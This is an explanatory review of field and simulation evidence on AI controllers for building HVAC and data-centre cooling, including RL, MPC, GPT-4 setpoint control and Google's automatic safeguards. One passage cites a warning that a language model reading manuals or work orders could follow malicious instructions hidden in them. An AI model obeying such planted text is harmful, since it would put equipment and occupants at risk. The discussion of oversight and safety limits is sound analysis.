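Published rules, with no learning, cut energy use by 45%, so the original control must have been poor. Savino and colleagues cite simulations in which Guideline 36 saved 31% in medium-sized commercial buildings, so the original control at Oak Ridge was probably worse than usual, or the test weather favoured the new rules. The rules alone achieved about two thirds of the measured RL saving and more than three quarters of the modelled one. An owner whose building runs on poor rules should estimate what better rules would save before crediting the whole improvement to AI.

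RL may still improve on Guideline 36. In Savino and colleagues' simulations, it used up to 17% less energy and kept temperatures and carbon dioxide closer to their limits. Their controller moved the central unit's dampers, coil valve and fan directly. They cite an earlier study in which RL only chose setpoints and had no clear advantage over Guideline 36. The benefit seems to depend on how much of the equipment RL controls, and letting it control dampers and valves directly requires more trust in it.

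*Enter the AHU (36th Chamber of ASHRAE)* (Deshpande, Casillas and colleagues, 2026) notes that most earlier analyses of Guideline 36 also relied on simulations, which overlook the difficulties of installing it.

### A controller that failed on hot days

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tested an RL controller in a 60-square-metre room fitted out as an office (Guo, Ham and colleagues, 2025, *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*). The researchers put heated mannequins at six desks and released carbon dioxide to imitate breathing. Between August and October 2023, the reference controller ran for 22 days and the RL controller for 9. During working hours, the RL controller could open the outdoor-air damper to 20% or 100% and set the chilled water to 6.7°C or 10°C. The reference controller always used 20% and 6.7°C.

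On mild days, with an average outdoor temperature below 24°C, the RL controller opened the damper fully and used warmer water. Cool outdoor air then did much of the cooling, and the chiller ran more efficiently. To allow for differences in weather, the team fitted a line relating energy use to outdoor temperature for each controller, and estimated the saving at 16.8%. More outdoor air also lowered the carbon dioxide level. The mechanism is convincing, but the RL line was fitted to only seven days of data. The reference controller also lacked a conventional rule that opens the damper when the outdoor air is cool enough, so the experiment is better evidence for using outdoor air than for learning when to use it.

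The RL controller ran on only two hot days, and it had hardly any energy advantage on them. On one of these days it started with the warmer water, which was sensible in the morning. In the heat of the day this water could no longer cool the room enough, but the controller did not lower the setpoint. After an hour, a fixed safety rule lowered it. This check was simple software and needed no operator on site.

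The researchers could not say for certain why the controller had failed. They suspected that its training had included too little hot weather and had been unstable. They also suspected their simulator, whose room temperature was typically within about 0.5°C of the measured one. When a real room gets too warm, the air returning from it warms the mixed air and adds to the cooling load, and the simulator had probably rarely produced that situation.

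Guo and colleagues then compared two RL methods in simulation. The original method used 48 combinations of settings, and the alternative used continuous settings. The alternative found a good strategy in fewer than 40 training runs, while the original took about 300 and still did not reach the best one. The alternative also used less energy and kept the room more comfortable, which makes it a good candidate for the next experiment. But the comparison relied on the same simulator that had failed to prepare the first controller for hot days, so it cannot show that the alternative would have coped with them.

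### Faults and changes introduced on purpose

Simulations can also show how sensor faults affect control. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, simulated 20 zones for 30 days. A simple rule without AI increased a zone's ventilation when carbon dioxide reached 1,000 parts per million (ppm). One version of the rule used the true concentration, and another used a sensor with drift, noise and missing readings. With normal drift, the two versions differed on 2.59% of decisions. With eight times as much drift, they differed on 7.00%, but energy use, comfort and the time above 1,000 ppm barely changed.

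This result is less reassuring than it looks because the ventilation rule had little effect to begin with. With perfect readings, carbon dioxide was above the threshold 41.3% of the time, compared with 48.2% when the extra ventilation never came on. The rule's whole benefit was 6.9 percentage points, and Saad Saoud counted only changes of at least 2 points as material. The simulated drift was also as likely to go up as down, whereas a batch of sensors that all read low would reduce ventilation in every room.

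Saad Saoud also tested a common automatic protection against bad readings, which uses the median of the last three values instead of the latest one. Under normal drift, this raised the disagreement from 2.59% to 6.31% without improving the outcome, probably because the median reacts late when a room fills up.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) trained a controller on one simulated building and then tested it on versions with poorer insulation. The controller kept the rooms comfortable, but energy use rose in every case. Some of that rise was unavoidable, since a poorly insulated building needs more heat. Measuring how much energy the outdated training wasted would require a comparison with a controller trained for the poorly insulated building.

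In Savino and colleagues' simulations, the RL controllers adapted to unfamiliar occupancy patterns without retuning. The small office where heat lamps replaced the students was a harder test, but *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that average daily temperature violations there were 0.07 degree-hours, compared with 1.04 under the reference controller. The controller was excellent by that measure, but the researchers noticed the unnecessary cooling when they checked the detailed operating data.

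A model can also tolerate bad data so well that it does not reveal them. The model in *Indoor thermal comfort management* (2025) could reliably detect a degraded sensor only when the added noise exceeded ±2°C. Tests like these are still uncommon. *Intelligent Building Automation and Energy Optimization* notes that most studies of occupancy prediction use test data from the same conditions as the training data and do not measure how performance declines when a building's use changes.

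### From a simulated saving to a measured one

Khabbazi and colleagues list a 2005 test with one of the starkest gaps between simulation and measurement. Researchers tried MPC in eight offices at a test facility in Ankeny, Iowa, with a cooling system that could store ice. In simulation the controller cut costs by 17–27%, but the measured saving over four days was negligible. That result does not support the simulated figure, though four days is too short to rule out a saving over a whole season. Khabbazi and colleagues recommend testing for at least seven days, ideally a month or more.

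Simulators are better at ranking controllers than at predicting savings, because every controller can face the same weather and faults. But the ranking depends on the objective, and it changed when Saad Saoud changed the weights given to air quality, energy and comfort. Fault injection tests only the faults somebody thought to inject. For example, if every point in the simulator has the correct label, no test will show what happens when an installer swaps two labels.

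In shadow mode, the software receives live readings from the real building and calculates its commands but does not send them. *From Data to Valves* describes a system that can take control after at least five hours in this mode if its predicted rate of comfort violations is below 40%, or if an operator approves. It loses control automatically if the measured rate reaches 60%. These limits are generous, and the first relies on a prediction. On some units, the system's original model had learned only that valves are open when rooms are hot, and on most units it predicted that moving the valve would have no effect. The developers added physical models with separate admission tests. Shadow mode can reveal missing data and implausible commands, but not how the room would respond to the commands, because they are never sent.

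## Field trials of AI controllers in occupied buildings

In a field trial, the controller's commands go to real equipment and a meter records the energy used. Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed every peer-reviewed field trial they knew of that used model predictive control (MPC) or reinforcement learning (RL) for HVAC. They found 104 papers describing 206 tests, the earliest from 2005. Of these tests, 161 were at working sites such as houses, offices and hospitals, and 45 were in laboratories. Only 23 tests used RL, so the review's averages mostly describe MPC.

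The reported saving is only as reliable as the baseline, the estimate of what the building would have used under the old controller. Two identical buildings would provide a good baseline, but hardly any researchers have them. Khabbazi and colleagues therefore looked at how each trial made its comparison. They kept only the tests that used a measured baseline, covered all or most of a building and lasted at least seven days.

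### How trials overstate savings

In 54 of the 206 tests, the researchers compared the metered energy use with a simulation of the old controller. The error in such simulations is often as large as the saving from advanced control, which is typically 10–20%. Suppose a building would have used 100 kWh a day under the old controller and uses 95 under the new one. If the simulation gives 110 for the old controller, the researchers will report a saving of 14% instead of the true 5%. If it gives 90, they will report an increase.

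In the review, tests with simulated baselines reported higher savings on average than tests with measured ones, although errors like these ought to cancel out over many trials. There were too few such tests to check the difference statistically, but Khabbazi and colleagues suspect unconscious bias, because researchers tune the simulation models by hand, under pressure to publish impressive results, and may settle on values that make the old controller look wasteful.

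A measured baseline has its own weakness because the old and new controllers run on different days. Researchers can adjust for the weather, and they can also alternate the two controllers so that a cold spell or a change in how people use the building affects both.

Most commercial tests (71%) controlled only part of a building, and heat flowing in from neighbouring rooms can make the savings look larger than they are. Suppose two neighbouring rooms are at 21°C and it is 0°C outside. Each loses 50 watts to the outdoors for every degree of temperature difference, so each needs 1,050 watts of heating. The wall between them also passes 50 watts for every degree of difference between the rooms. If an AI controller lets one room cool to 18°C, that room loses 900 watts to the outdoors and receives 150 from its neighbour. Its heater then supplies only 750 watts, an apparent saving of 29%. But the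 neighbour's heater has to supply the extra 150 watts, so the true saving is 150 watts, or 14% of what the controlled room used before.

The review's figures fit this explanation. In commercial buildings, energy savings averaged 27% where the controller ran part of the building and 13% where it ran all of it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In homes the gap was much smaller, 25% against 23%. However, the partial and whole-building trials involved different buildings and teams, so borrowed heat may not account for all of the commercial gap. Researchers who control only a few rooms may also pick the rooms that waste the most energy.

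Short trials can overstate the savings from a controller that keeps rooms cooler. Concrete, brick and furniture store heat, and as the rooms cool, these materials release some of it into the air, which reduces the heating needed for the first few days. Suppose an office uses 200 kWh of heat a day, and running it 1°C cooler saves 10 kWh a day, or 5%. Cooling the structure by that one degree also releases 60 kWh, once. A three-day trial would show a saving of 90 kWh out of 600, or 15%. A 30-day trial would show 360 kWh out of 6,000, or 6%.

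The error is larger if the old controller runs straight afterwards, because it has to put the 60 kWh back. It then uses 660 kWh over its three days, against 510 kWh for the new controller, so the new controller appears to save 23%. Alternating the controllers every few days therefore makes this problem worse, although it reduces the effect of weather on the comparison. In the review, average cost savings in homes were 57% in tests shorter than a week and 22% in longer ones. Khabbazi and colleagues offer heat storage only as a conjecture to explain this difference, but the physics is simple, and a trial of a month or more largely avoids the problem.

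### Savings in the more reliable trials

After Khabbazi and colleagues applied the filters and dropped 16 tests with incomplete reporting, 53 tests from 30 papers remained. The other 71% of papers used methods that may give unreliable savings estimates. In the remaining tests, cost savings averaged 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings, and energy savings averaged 22% and 15%. The cost and energy averages come from different sets of tests because not every trial reported both figures.

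The averages give longer tests more weight:

average saving = sum of (saving × days) ÷ total days

For example, weighted by duration, a 40% saving over 3 days and a 10% saving over 60 days average (40 × 3 + 10 × 60) ÷ 63, or 11.4%. A simple average would be 25%, because three days of data would count as much as two months. But weighting by duration counts a day in a small house as much as a day in a hospital, and one very long trial can dominate the result.

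Energy savings in the 53 tests ranged from −0.4% to 60.4%. The range was wider before filtering. Tests of MPC in nine houses in Oklahoma and Florida, lasting 2 to 24 days, produced results from a 91% saving to a 30% increase in energy use. Only 9% of papers gave a confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data. Without one, an owner cannot tell whether a reported saving of 15% is distinguishable from zero.

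Publication bias probably also raises the averages, since a team whose controller saved nothing has less reason to write a paper. The 13% and 16% averages come from specialist teams working in buildings they could get access to, so savings in other buildings may well be lower.

Khabbazi and colleagues expected larger savings where electricity prices vary in complicated ways. A human expert can write good rules for a flat price, but this is harder with hourly prices and peak demand charges. Too few reliable tests remained to check whether savings were larger. In the commercial tests, 79% used a flat price, so if Khabbazi and colleagues are right, the existing trials may understate the value of AI control under complex prices.

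The review covers HVAC in residential and commercial buildings, so its averages do not extend to district heating, where one plant sends hot water to many buildings through underground pipes. A trial there would face the same problems on a larger scale. If the controller lowered the water temperature, the pipes and every connected building would release stored heat for the first few days. A meter at the plant would cover every building, so heat moving between neighbours would not distort the result. But the meter would not show whether the last building on the line had become too cold, so someone would also have to measure temperatures there.

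### RL and MPC in the same house

Few researchers have tried MPC and RL in the same building. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2026) compares one controller of each kind in an occupied house in West Lafayette, Indiana. The detached 1920s house has a floor area of 208 square metres. A heat pump warms it, with much less efficient electric heaters as backup. Every hour, the controller planned the next 24 hours and sent a setpoint to the thermostat, while the manufacturer's controls ran the equipment. The occupants asked for 18°C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20°C the rest of the time.

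The team alternated MPC with ordinary thermostat control in the winter of 2022–23. They ran RL for a month in early 2025 and compared it with the thermostat data from two years before, so any change in the house or its occupants in between would distort RL's result. After removing incomplete days, the team had 65 days of thermostat data and 23 days for each AI controller.

After adjustment for outdoor temperature, MPC used 18.1% less energy than the baseline and RL used 20.9% less. The 95% confidence intervals ran from about 4% to 31% for MPC and from 3% to 38% for RL, so even a month-long trial can leave the savings very uncertain.

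Part of the saving came from better use of the equipment. On one cold day, the backup heaters came on three times under the baseline and once under each AI controller. On a milder day, the RL controller raised the setpoint in two steps in the morning, which kept demand within the heat pump's capacity.

Part of the energy savings came from keeping the house colder. The average indoor temperature was 19.9°C under the baseline, 19.1°C under MPC and 18.3°C under RL, while the occupants' requested settings averaged 19.5°C. Mulayim and colleagues also compared energy use at equal differences between indoor and outdoor temperature, which removes the effect of cooler rooms. The savings then fell to 11.3% for MPC and 8.0% for RL. By this measure, more than half of RL's saving came from lower temperatures. The difference between the two controllers was not statistically significant in either analysis.

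The occupants reported discomfort three times during the RL month. They did so once on the second day, when the house got cold before the controller adjusted, and twice in mid-February, when the house was at the 18°C they had requested for that time. A controller can therefore meet the stated requirement and still leave people cold. A standard comfort formula predicted that 14% of people would be dissatisfied under RL, 10% under MPC and 7% under the baseline; practitioners usually accept up to 10%.

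The RL controller's model also came to predict that sunlight cools the house, which is physically absurd. The controller still saved energy, perhaps because the rest of the model kept a sensible physical structure. A human check before the trial may also have helped. The researchers simulated an hour with the heating fully on. Some versions of the model seemed to underestimate the heating's effect considerably, although they had predicted temperatures more accurately than the version the team chose. The training data contained mostly constant setpoints, the same lack of variation that caused errors in the models Raisch, Koch and colleagues tested in simulation. Software could also run the heating test, but somebody first has to know that it is needed and what result would be plausible.

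Most of the problems during the trial came from the controller's connections to other systems. The RL controller stopped five times because an outside data service or the measuring system failed, and it was down for about seven days in total. Each repair took half a day to two days of work, so one month of operation required 2.5 to 10 days of repairs. Mulayim and colleagues cite a comparison in a commercial test building where communication errors also caused many of the failures.

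A lost command does more harm to a controller that keeps learning, because if the log records the command as carried out, the controller learns from a setpoint change that never happened. The team recommends reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using the data. This check does not need a person, and neither did the rule that stopped both controllers from setting the house below 17°C.

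*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* reports running an RL controller in another real home after training it in simulation. The controller kept the heating water at a steady temperature of around 34°C. It closed the valves to some zones completely while their rooms were still warming or cooling only slowly, which is sensible because a heated floor keeps releasing heat. The trial is evidence of stable control, but showing a saving would require comparing the controller with the old one in similar weather.

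### Language models in a real office

A language model can read a written description of a building and answer with a setpoint, without training on that building. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of such uses. Only four reached the pilot stage, and none reported sustained operation. Of the 15 studies on control, 12 used only simulation. One group of researchers described its project on a hospital's chillers as a field study, but had tested the controller in a simulation calibrated to the plant.

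The only trial of language-model control in a real building was a Mitsubishi Electric project. *Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which took place in early 2024 in a rented 322-square-metre office in Yokohama, Japan. Every two hours during the working day, OpenAI's GPT-4 chose setpoints for seven heating and cooling units. Its prompt contained room temperatures, weather, estimated power use, earlier results and staff comfort ratings from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). On some days the team added GPT-4V, a version that reads images, to describe a floor map showing where people were and which areas were warm.

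The team knew from a preliminary test that GPT-4 was unreliable with numbers. They gave it four imaginary rooms at 19, 23, 25 and 20°C and asked how strongly to cool each one towards 22°C. In the answer they report, GPT-4 set stronger cooling for the 19°C room than for the 23°C room. Only about 30% of attempts ranked the rooms consistently. In the office trial, repeated answers to the same prompt still varied by around 2°C.

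Sawada and colleagues therefore ran each request ten times and used the most common answer. They also gave GPT-4 a permitted range of 18–26°C, but only in the prompt, so its answers could in principle fall outside the range. The 17°C limit in the Indiana house was a fixed rule outside the learned controller. In Yokohama, human operators checked the settings for safety. The system is also designed for occupants to enter the new setpoints at the thermostats, so they can refuse a bad one.

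Average electricity use was 82.4 kWh a day with the office's usual constant setpoint of 23°C. It fell by 48% to 42.9 kWh with GPT-4 alone, and by 35% to 53.6 kWh with GPT-4V added. Comfort ratings were about 26% closer to neutral under both AI versions. GPT-4 alone could switch off a unit while people were sitting nearby, because it had no information about them unless they sent feedback. The GPT-4V version, which had the map, took their presence into account, which may explain part of its higher energy use.

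Weather does not seem to explain the saving, which was larger after adjusting for outdoor temperature and the number of people present. The trial's weak point is its reference controller, which held 23°C all day, whereas GPT-4 often chose about 20°C and switched off unneeded units. A simple timetable with a 20°C setpoint might have saved much of the same energy, but the trial did not include one.

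The data are also thin: GPT-4 alone ran on 13 days, and the published averages and confidence intervals imply only about five days with the constant setpoint. The office was one rented space in a larger building, so it could have drawn heat from its neighbours, and the trial would fail Khabbazi and colleagues' filter for this reason. Neubauer and colleagues classify this use of language models as "near-term", which seems optimistic given that the trial covered one office in one winter.

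Sawada and colleagues later gave the recorded data to GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each model to justify its setpoints from the data, then compared a single answer with the average of ten answers the same model gave when it wasn't asked for a justification. Gemini 2.0 came within 0.5°C of its own average 92% of the time and o1 63% of the time. This measures the models' consistency rather than their accuracy. Much stronger models now exist, so these figures are a poor guide to current ones. A stronger model would still depend on the same sensors, map and comfort ratings. If a temperature sensor read 2°C high, better reasoning might help the model notice a conflict with the comfort ratings, but someone would still have to find out which was wrong.

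Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 studies, none of which let a language model run safety-critical equipment without human oversight. They argue that doing so would require enforced limits, a conventional fallback controller and independent monitoring of the sensors, and that current prototypes have none of these. They also warn that a model reading manuals and work orders could follow malicious instructions hidden in them.

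Descriptions of these systems often mention a "human in the loop", but that person does not always check the controller's decisions. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (2025) describes a controller, tested in simulation, that learns users' preferences from their feedback. A user can report that a room is cold, but usually cannot tell whether the cause is a bad setpoint, a stuck valve or a faulty sensor.

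### Expert work and expert checking

The savings in field trials depend on a lot of expert work, and few researchers report how much. Only 13 of the 104 papers that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed gave any information on the costs of installing, running or maintaining the controller. One of the 13 describes an MPC trial that David Blum and colleagues ran in an office. The trial took 239 person-days of work: 70 for preparation, 79 for developing and integrating the model, 30 for the controller's software and 60 for deployment, which included commissioning, connecting the controller to the BMS and maintenance. According to Sawada and colleagues, the trial cut HVAC energy use by 40% over two months.

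The MPC controller in the Indiana house took about 190 days of work. Mulayim and colleagues explain that a doctoral student did this work while installing such a controller for the first time, though Khabbazi and colleagues call the days engineer-days. About 150 days went into work that nobody would have to repeat for the next house, such as setting up a database. The other 40 were specific to the house: 20 for fitting the models, 10 for tuning and 10 for maintenance. The RL controller took about 45 more days, even though it used the existing infrastructure.

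Experience should reduce these figures considerably. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that the next house would take nine days for MPC or six for RL, including four days in either case to install sensors and connect the thermostat. But they estimate that one engineer-day costs more than $1,000, which is several years of savings in a typical home, so even six days of work would take well over a decade to pay back. In Khabbazi and colleagues' review, savings in a low-energy Danish house would total only about €1,200 over ten years.

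More work can be worthwhile in larger buildings because their bills are larger. In one commercial trial, the hardware for MPC cost only $975, and the researchers estimated that the infrastructure would pay for itself in 13 heating months. Another team, which ran MPC in a Swiss office for seven months, warned that engineering costs might outweigh the savings unless much of the modelling could be automated.

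Most of this labour goes into work other than checking. A company can write the controller's software once and spread the cost over thousands of customers, but somebody still has to make sure that the sensors in each building read correctly and that commands reach the equipment, although software can do part of this too. The totals therefore show that experts contributed heavily to the savings, but not how much of them depended on the experts' checks.

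To measure the effect of expert checking, researchers would have to run the same controller with and without it. Neither Khabbazi and colleagues' review nor the house and office trials make this comparison. In Yokohama, for instance, operators checked GPT-4's settings throughout, so the 48% reduction is the combined result of the model and the operators.

The closest evidence comes from a later test in the Indiana house. Mulayim and colleagues used the same MPC method for cooling and reused their model-fitting code without tuning it. Installation took only two days, but the model was not accurate enough to deliver the savings they had achieved with heating. This suggests that expert tuning had helped, but the test cannot show how much because cooling is a different task from heating. Tuning a model is also different from checking it on site.

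A proper trial would need two groups of similar buildings with the same controller and the same automatic limits, and an engineer who visited only one group. It could not simply alternate checked and unchecked weeks in one building, because a sensor that the engineer recalibrates in one week stays accurate in the next. The researchers would have to count the engineer's hours as a cost and measure comfort and air quality as well as energy, since an engineer who corrects a damper supplying too little fresh air may raise energy use.

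## Google's data centres and two commercial chiller plants

Google's data centres allow a rough comparison of AI control with and without human checking. From 2016, operators there received recommendations from an AI system and carried them out by hand. By 2018, the software was sending its settings directly to the cooling plant. Google changed other things over the same period, so comparing the savings before and after does not isolate the effect of the operators' review. But the operators had asked about automatic control, and their reasons are relevant to the drawbacks of human checking. DeepMind and Google later worked with Trane to adapt the algorithm to two commercial chiller plants, and their account of that project is far more detailed.

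### Recommendations by email

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and data centres remove it with the same kinds of chillers, pumps and cooling towers as a large office building. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe neural networks that predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy use of its computers. At a PUE of 1.12, cooling, electrical losses and other overheads add 12% to the computers' energy use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to screen out recommendations that would break the plant's operating limits.

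The team tested the system at a live data centre by switching the recommendations on and off. Cooling energy fell by 40% and the PUE overhead by 15%, which implies that cooling made up about 37.5% of the overhead. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, a 15% cut would lower the overhead from 0.12 to 0.102 and total electricity use by 1.6%. Evans and Gao published a graph of one typical day, on which the PUE dropped sharply when the team turned the recommendations on and rose again when it turned them off. This is good evidence that the recommended settings caused the drop, but one day of data cannot show the saving over a year of changing weather.

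Jim Gao, a mechanical engineer who had helped design the cooling system, later recalled the pilot at a couple of data centres in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*. At one of them, in Iowa, Gao and the plant operators thought the recommended settings had to be wrong. They tried them anyway, and energy use fell sharply.

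Gao now runs Phaidra, a company that sells AI control, so he has an interest in telling the story this way. His account is still plausible, because people who have only seen a plant run one way have little basis for judging unfamiliar settings. Trying those settings was also fairly safe, because the recommendations stayed within limits the engineers had already set, such as how quickly a chiller may switch on and off, and the meter soon showed the result.

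Some later accounts inflate the pilot's results. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes a 40% reduction across Google's global fleet and a 15% improvement in PUE itself. A 15% cut in a PUE of 1.12 would give 0.95, which is impossible because a building cannot use less energy than the computers inside it.

### The operators' case for automatic control

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators had learned from the recommendations, for example to spread the cooling load across more equipment. But they found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they wanted to know whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. Gao recalled in the interview that the operators were tired of checking their email about every 15 minutes and typing in the settings. The automatic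 system acts every five minutes.

This is direct evidence that approving every action takes a lot of labour and limits how often the software can act. It does not show whether the approvals were useful, because neither of Google's posts reports how many recommendations operators rejected or how many of those would have caused trouble.

Google replaced the approvals with eight published safeguards. The software estimates its confidence that each possible action is good and discards any in which it has low confidence. It then checks the remaining actions in the cloud against safety limits defined by the operators. The data centre's control system checks the chosen action again, against its own limits, before carrying it out. If continuous monitoring detects a broken limit, the plant moves gradually to a neutral state to avoid sudden changes. The cloud software and the plant stay in constant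 communication. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the site's conventional rules then take over.

The second check protects the plant if the cloud software has a bug or its limits are out of date. It may not help with a faulty sensor, because both checks could rely on the same wrong reading. Gamble and Gao do not say whether the local limits use separate instruments. The operators' main work moved from judging each action to defining the limits and watching the plant. Google also restricted the software to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, accepting smaller savings in return for reliability.

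### 12%, 30% and 40%

Gamble and Gao report an improvement of 12% at the launch of automatic control, rising to around 30% over nine months. They measured electricity use in kilowatts per ton of cooling and compared it with the plants' performance before AI control. For example, a plant that went from 0.50 kW per ton to 0.35 would have improved by 30%. This measure allows for changes in how much heat the servers give off, but not for the weather, even though a ton of cooling takes less electricity on a cold day.

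The published graph plots a trailing twelve-month figure, which evens out the seasons. At launch, that window covers months before automatic control, and Google does not explain in the post how it treated them. Some of the rise from 12% to 30% may therefore have come from months of automatic operation replacing those earlier months. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to learning from more data. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, said the AI learned to produce colder water than normal in winter, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

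The 40% saving comes from an on-off test of cooling energy at a live data centre, while the 30% saving comes from comparing several data centres with their own past, under tighter limits. The difference between the two figures therefore does not show whether removing the operators reduced the savings.

### Three hours of exploration on a server floor

Google researchers built a separate controller for the fans and water valves that cool the server floor. Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, started with a model that predicted no change. For three hours they changed every fan and valve setting in random steps of limited size, within a safe range taken from past records. The software fitted a linear model to the results and used it to plan the settings, updating the plan every 30 seconds.

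They compared this model with one trained on a week of routine operation, which had 56 times as much data but little variation in the settings. The controller ran the floor for about a day with each model. Under similar conditions, the controller with the three-hour model had a 6.5% lower cost score and stayed closer to its temperature and pressure targets.

In one respect this result weakens the case for expert work. Setting up cooling control for a new server floor with existing methods typically takes weeks of configuration and testing, and here a few hours of exploration replaced much of that work. The researchers still supplied the safe range and told the model which sensors and cooling units were close enough to affect each other.

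The controller's running cost in dollars was 6% lower than that of the old local controllers when it used the same kind of temperature target, and about 9% lower when it controlled the air in front of the servers directly. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 17.9% cost reduction from the same experiment. That figure matches the fall in the controller's cost score, from 142.2 to 116.7, which Lazic and colleagues distinguish from the cost in dollars. Their paper does not criticise the 40% claim for its lack of peer review, although the 2026 paper credits them with doing so.

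### How the chiller-plant controller chose its settings

Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to the one that cools Google's data centres, so their paper is the best public guide to both systems. The commercial plants were harder to control because they had several chillers to coordinate and demand for cooling varied with the number of people in the buildings.

The software retrained ten neural networks every day. Each took in the 50 measurements and 12 proposed settings and produced 25 predictions. One was the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. The other 24 were the highest or lowest values that certain measurements would reach in that time, such as the highest supply water temperature. The ten networks, together called an ensemble, had the same structure but started from different random values and were trained on the data in different orders. The software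 used the spread of their predictions to measure uncertainty.

Every five minutes, the controller generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied all the limits on its actions. It then applied the 24 limits on predicted results. For a measurement that must stay below a limit, a combination survived only if:

average prediction + spread ≤ limit

Here the spread is the standard deviation of the ten predictions. From the survivors, the controller usually picked the combination with the lowest value of:

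average predicted power + spread

Suppose the supply water must not exceed 45°F and three combinations remain after the first step:

| Combination | Predicted power | Spread | Warmest water | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 kW | 5 kW | 44.0°F | 0.3°F |
| B | 290 kW | 20 kW | 44.2°F | 0.3°F |
| C | 280 kW | 3 kW | 44.8°F | 0.4°F |

C has the lowest predicted power, but 44.8 + 0.4 is 45.2°F, so the controller discards it. A scores 305 and B scores 310, so it picks A. In about 5% of cases, the controller explored by subtracting the spread instead of adding it. A then scores 295 and B scores 270, and the controller is more likely to try B, because B might turn out to be much better and trying it would provide new information. Explored settings still had to pass both sets of limits.

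The engineers wrote rules for how many chillers to run instead of using the networks. A chiller could switch at most once every two hours, so this decision needed a forecast much longer than 15 minutes. The engineers based the rules on their knowledge of the plant and its past data. The learned part of the controller set the remaining settings.

### Two three-month trials

One site was a university plant that cools several campus buildings. The other was a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months, with the AI controller and the conventional sequence of operations running on alternate days. Luo and colleagues dropped the first two hours after each handover, so that one controller's effects did not count towards the other's result. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers within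 each group, and weighted each group by its share of the time. For example, if the AI saved 12% in mild hours and 4% in hot hours, and 70% of the hours were mild and 30% hot, the overall saving would be 9.6%.

The AI controller used about 9% less plant energy than the conventional sequence at one site and 13% less at the other. It kept to the limits on temperatures and other measurements about as often as the conventional sequence. The test covered only two plants, but it is much stronger evidence than either of Google's data-centre figures because it used a measured baseline and alternating days, and corrected for both weather and load.

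The trials took place between the warm and cool seasons. Luo and colleagues thought the result would probably hold across the year because the trials covered a range of weather. But their breakdown shows smaller savings at high temperatures and high loads, when the machines run near full capacity and the controller has fewer options. A plant in a hot climate would probably save less.

The conventional sequence was also better than usual, because the partners had tuned it before the trials during retro-commissioning, a round of testing and adjustment in an existing building. Luo and colleagues infer that the AI would save more against an average plant. That is likely, but part of the larger saving would come from correcting poor rules, which an engineer can do without AI.

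Savings grew during the trial for which the paper plots them over time. Luo and colleagues suggest that the model improved with more data, that autumn weather left more room for optimisation, or that software fixes made during the trial helped. If the fixes helped, part of the published saving came from engineers' work on the controller while it ran.

### Limits that left no possible action

There were 59 limits on the controller's actions and 24 on the plant's measurements. Some were simple ranges, but one capped a water temperature at a level that varied with another measurement, between values that the facility manager had chosen and might later change. Limits that are each sensible can be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose one limit requires a flow of at least 2,000 gallons per minute, a second keeps each pump below 1,800, and a third allows only one pump at low load. No action at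 low load would then satisfy all three.

When this happened in practice, the conventional sequence took over. The engineers traced the conflict and worked out with Trane which limits the plant really needed. Some other limits were so tight that the conventional sequence broke them too.

Experts were needed because only they knew what the plant and its occupants required, but they also wrote the faulty limits that caused the trouble. Luo and colleagues call the process time-consuming and prone to error. If a mistake left no permitted action, the fallback kept the cooling running, though with smaller savings. Forgetting to write a limit would not have triggered the fallback.

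### Tests written from physical knowledge

The most instructive failure was in the early models. They predicted energy use well, but their predictions did not depend on the controller's actions, because the conventional control sequence had hardly varied many of the settings.

The engineers responded by writing tests of cause and effect. They collected a few dozen relationships between settings and results from HVAC experts and past data. For example, the data showed that in one range of outdoor conditions, two chillers used more power than one at a load of about 200 tons but less at 800 tons. To test a model on this relationship, the engineers took a moment from the records when two chillers were running at low load, changed the number of chillers to one and left every other input the same. They then compared the model's predicted change in energy use with the expected change. If switching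 off the second chiller should save 40 kW but the model predicts no change, the model fails the test, even if it forecasts total power accurately.

With many such tests, the team needed a single score:

score = average of |predicted change − expected change| ÷ typical size of the change

They averaged within each relationship first, then across all of them. They chose the divisor for energy use by hand, because most of the variation in energy use came from the weather. The score became the main basis for deciding whether to put a new model into service.

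To fix the problem the tests had exposed, the engineers kept only 50 of the 176 available measurements and gave different predictions separate parts of the network, each with its own inputs. In some cases this raised the ordinary forecast error, which they accepted to get a model that responded correctly to its settings. The model still did not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use, so the team trained it only on data from the AI controller's own operation, although the conventional sequence had supplied about ten times as much.

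Luo and colleagues call the tests crucial, but they could not run the plants with and without each remedy, because the trials were short and conditions kept changing. Nobody knows, therefore, how much of the 9% and 13% savings depended on this work. Once the engineers had written the relationships down, software generated the tests and calculated the score, so the work did not require a person to watch the plant. The physics is much the same in other chiller plants, so part of the engineers' knowledge should be reusable, but the size of each effect has to be determined for each plant.

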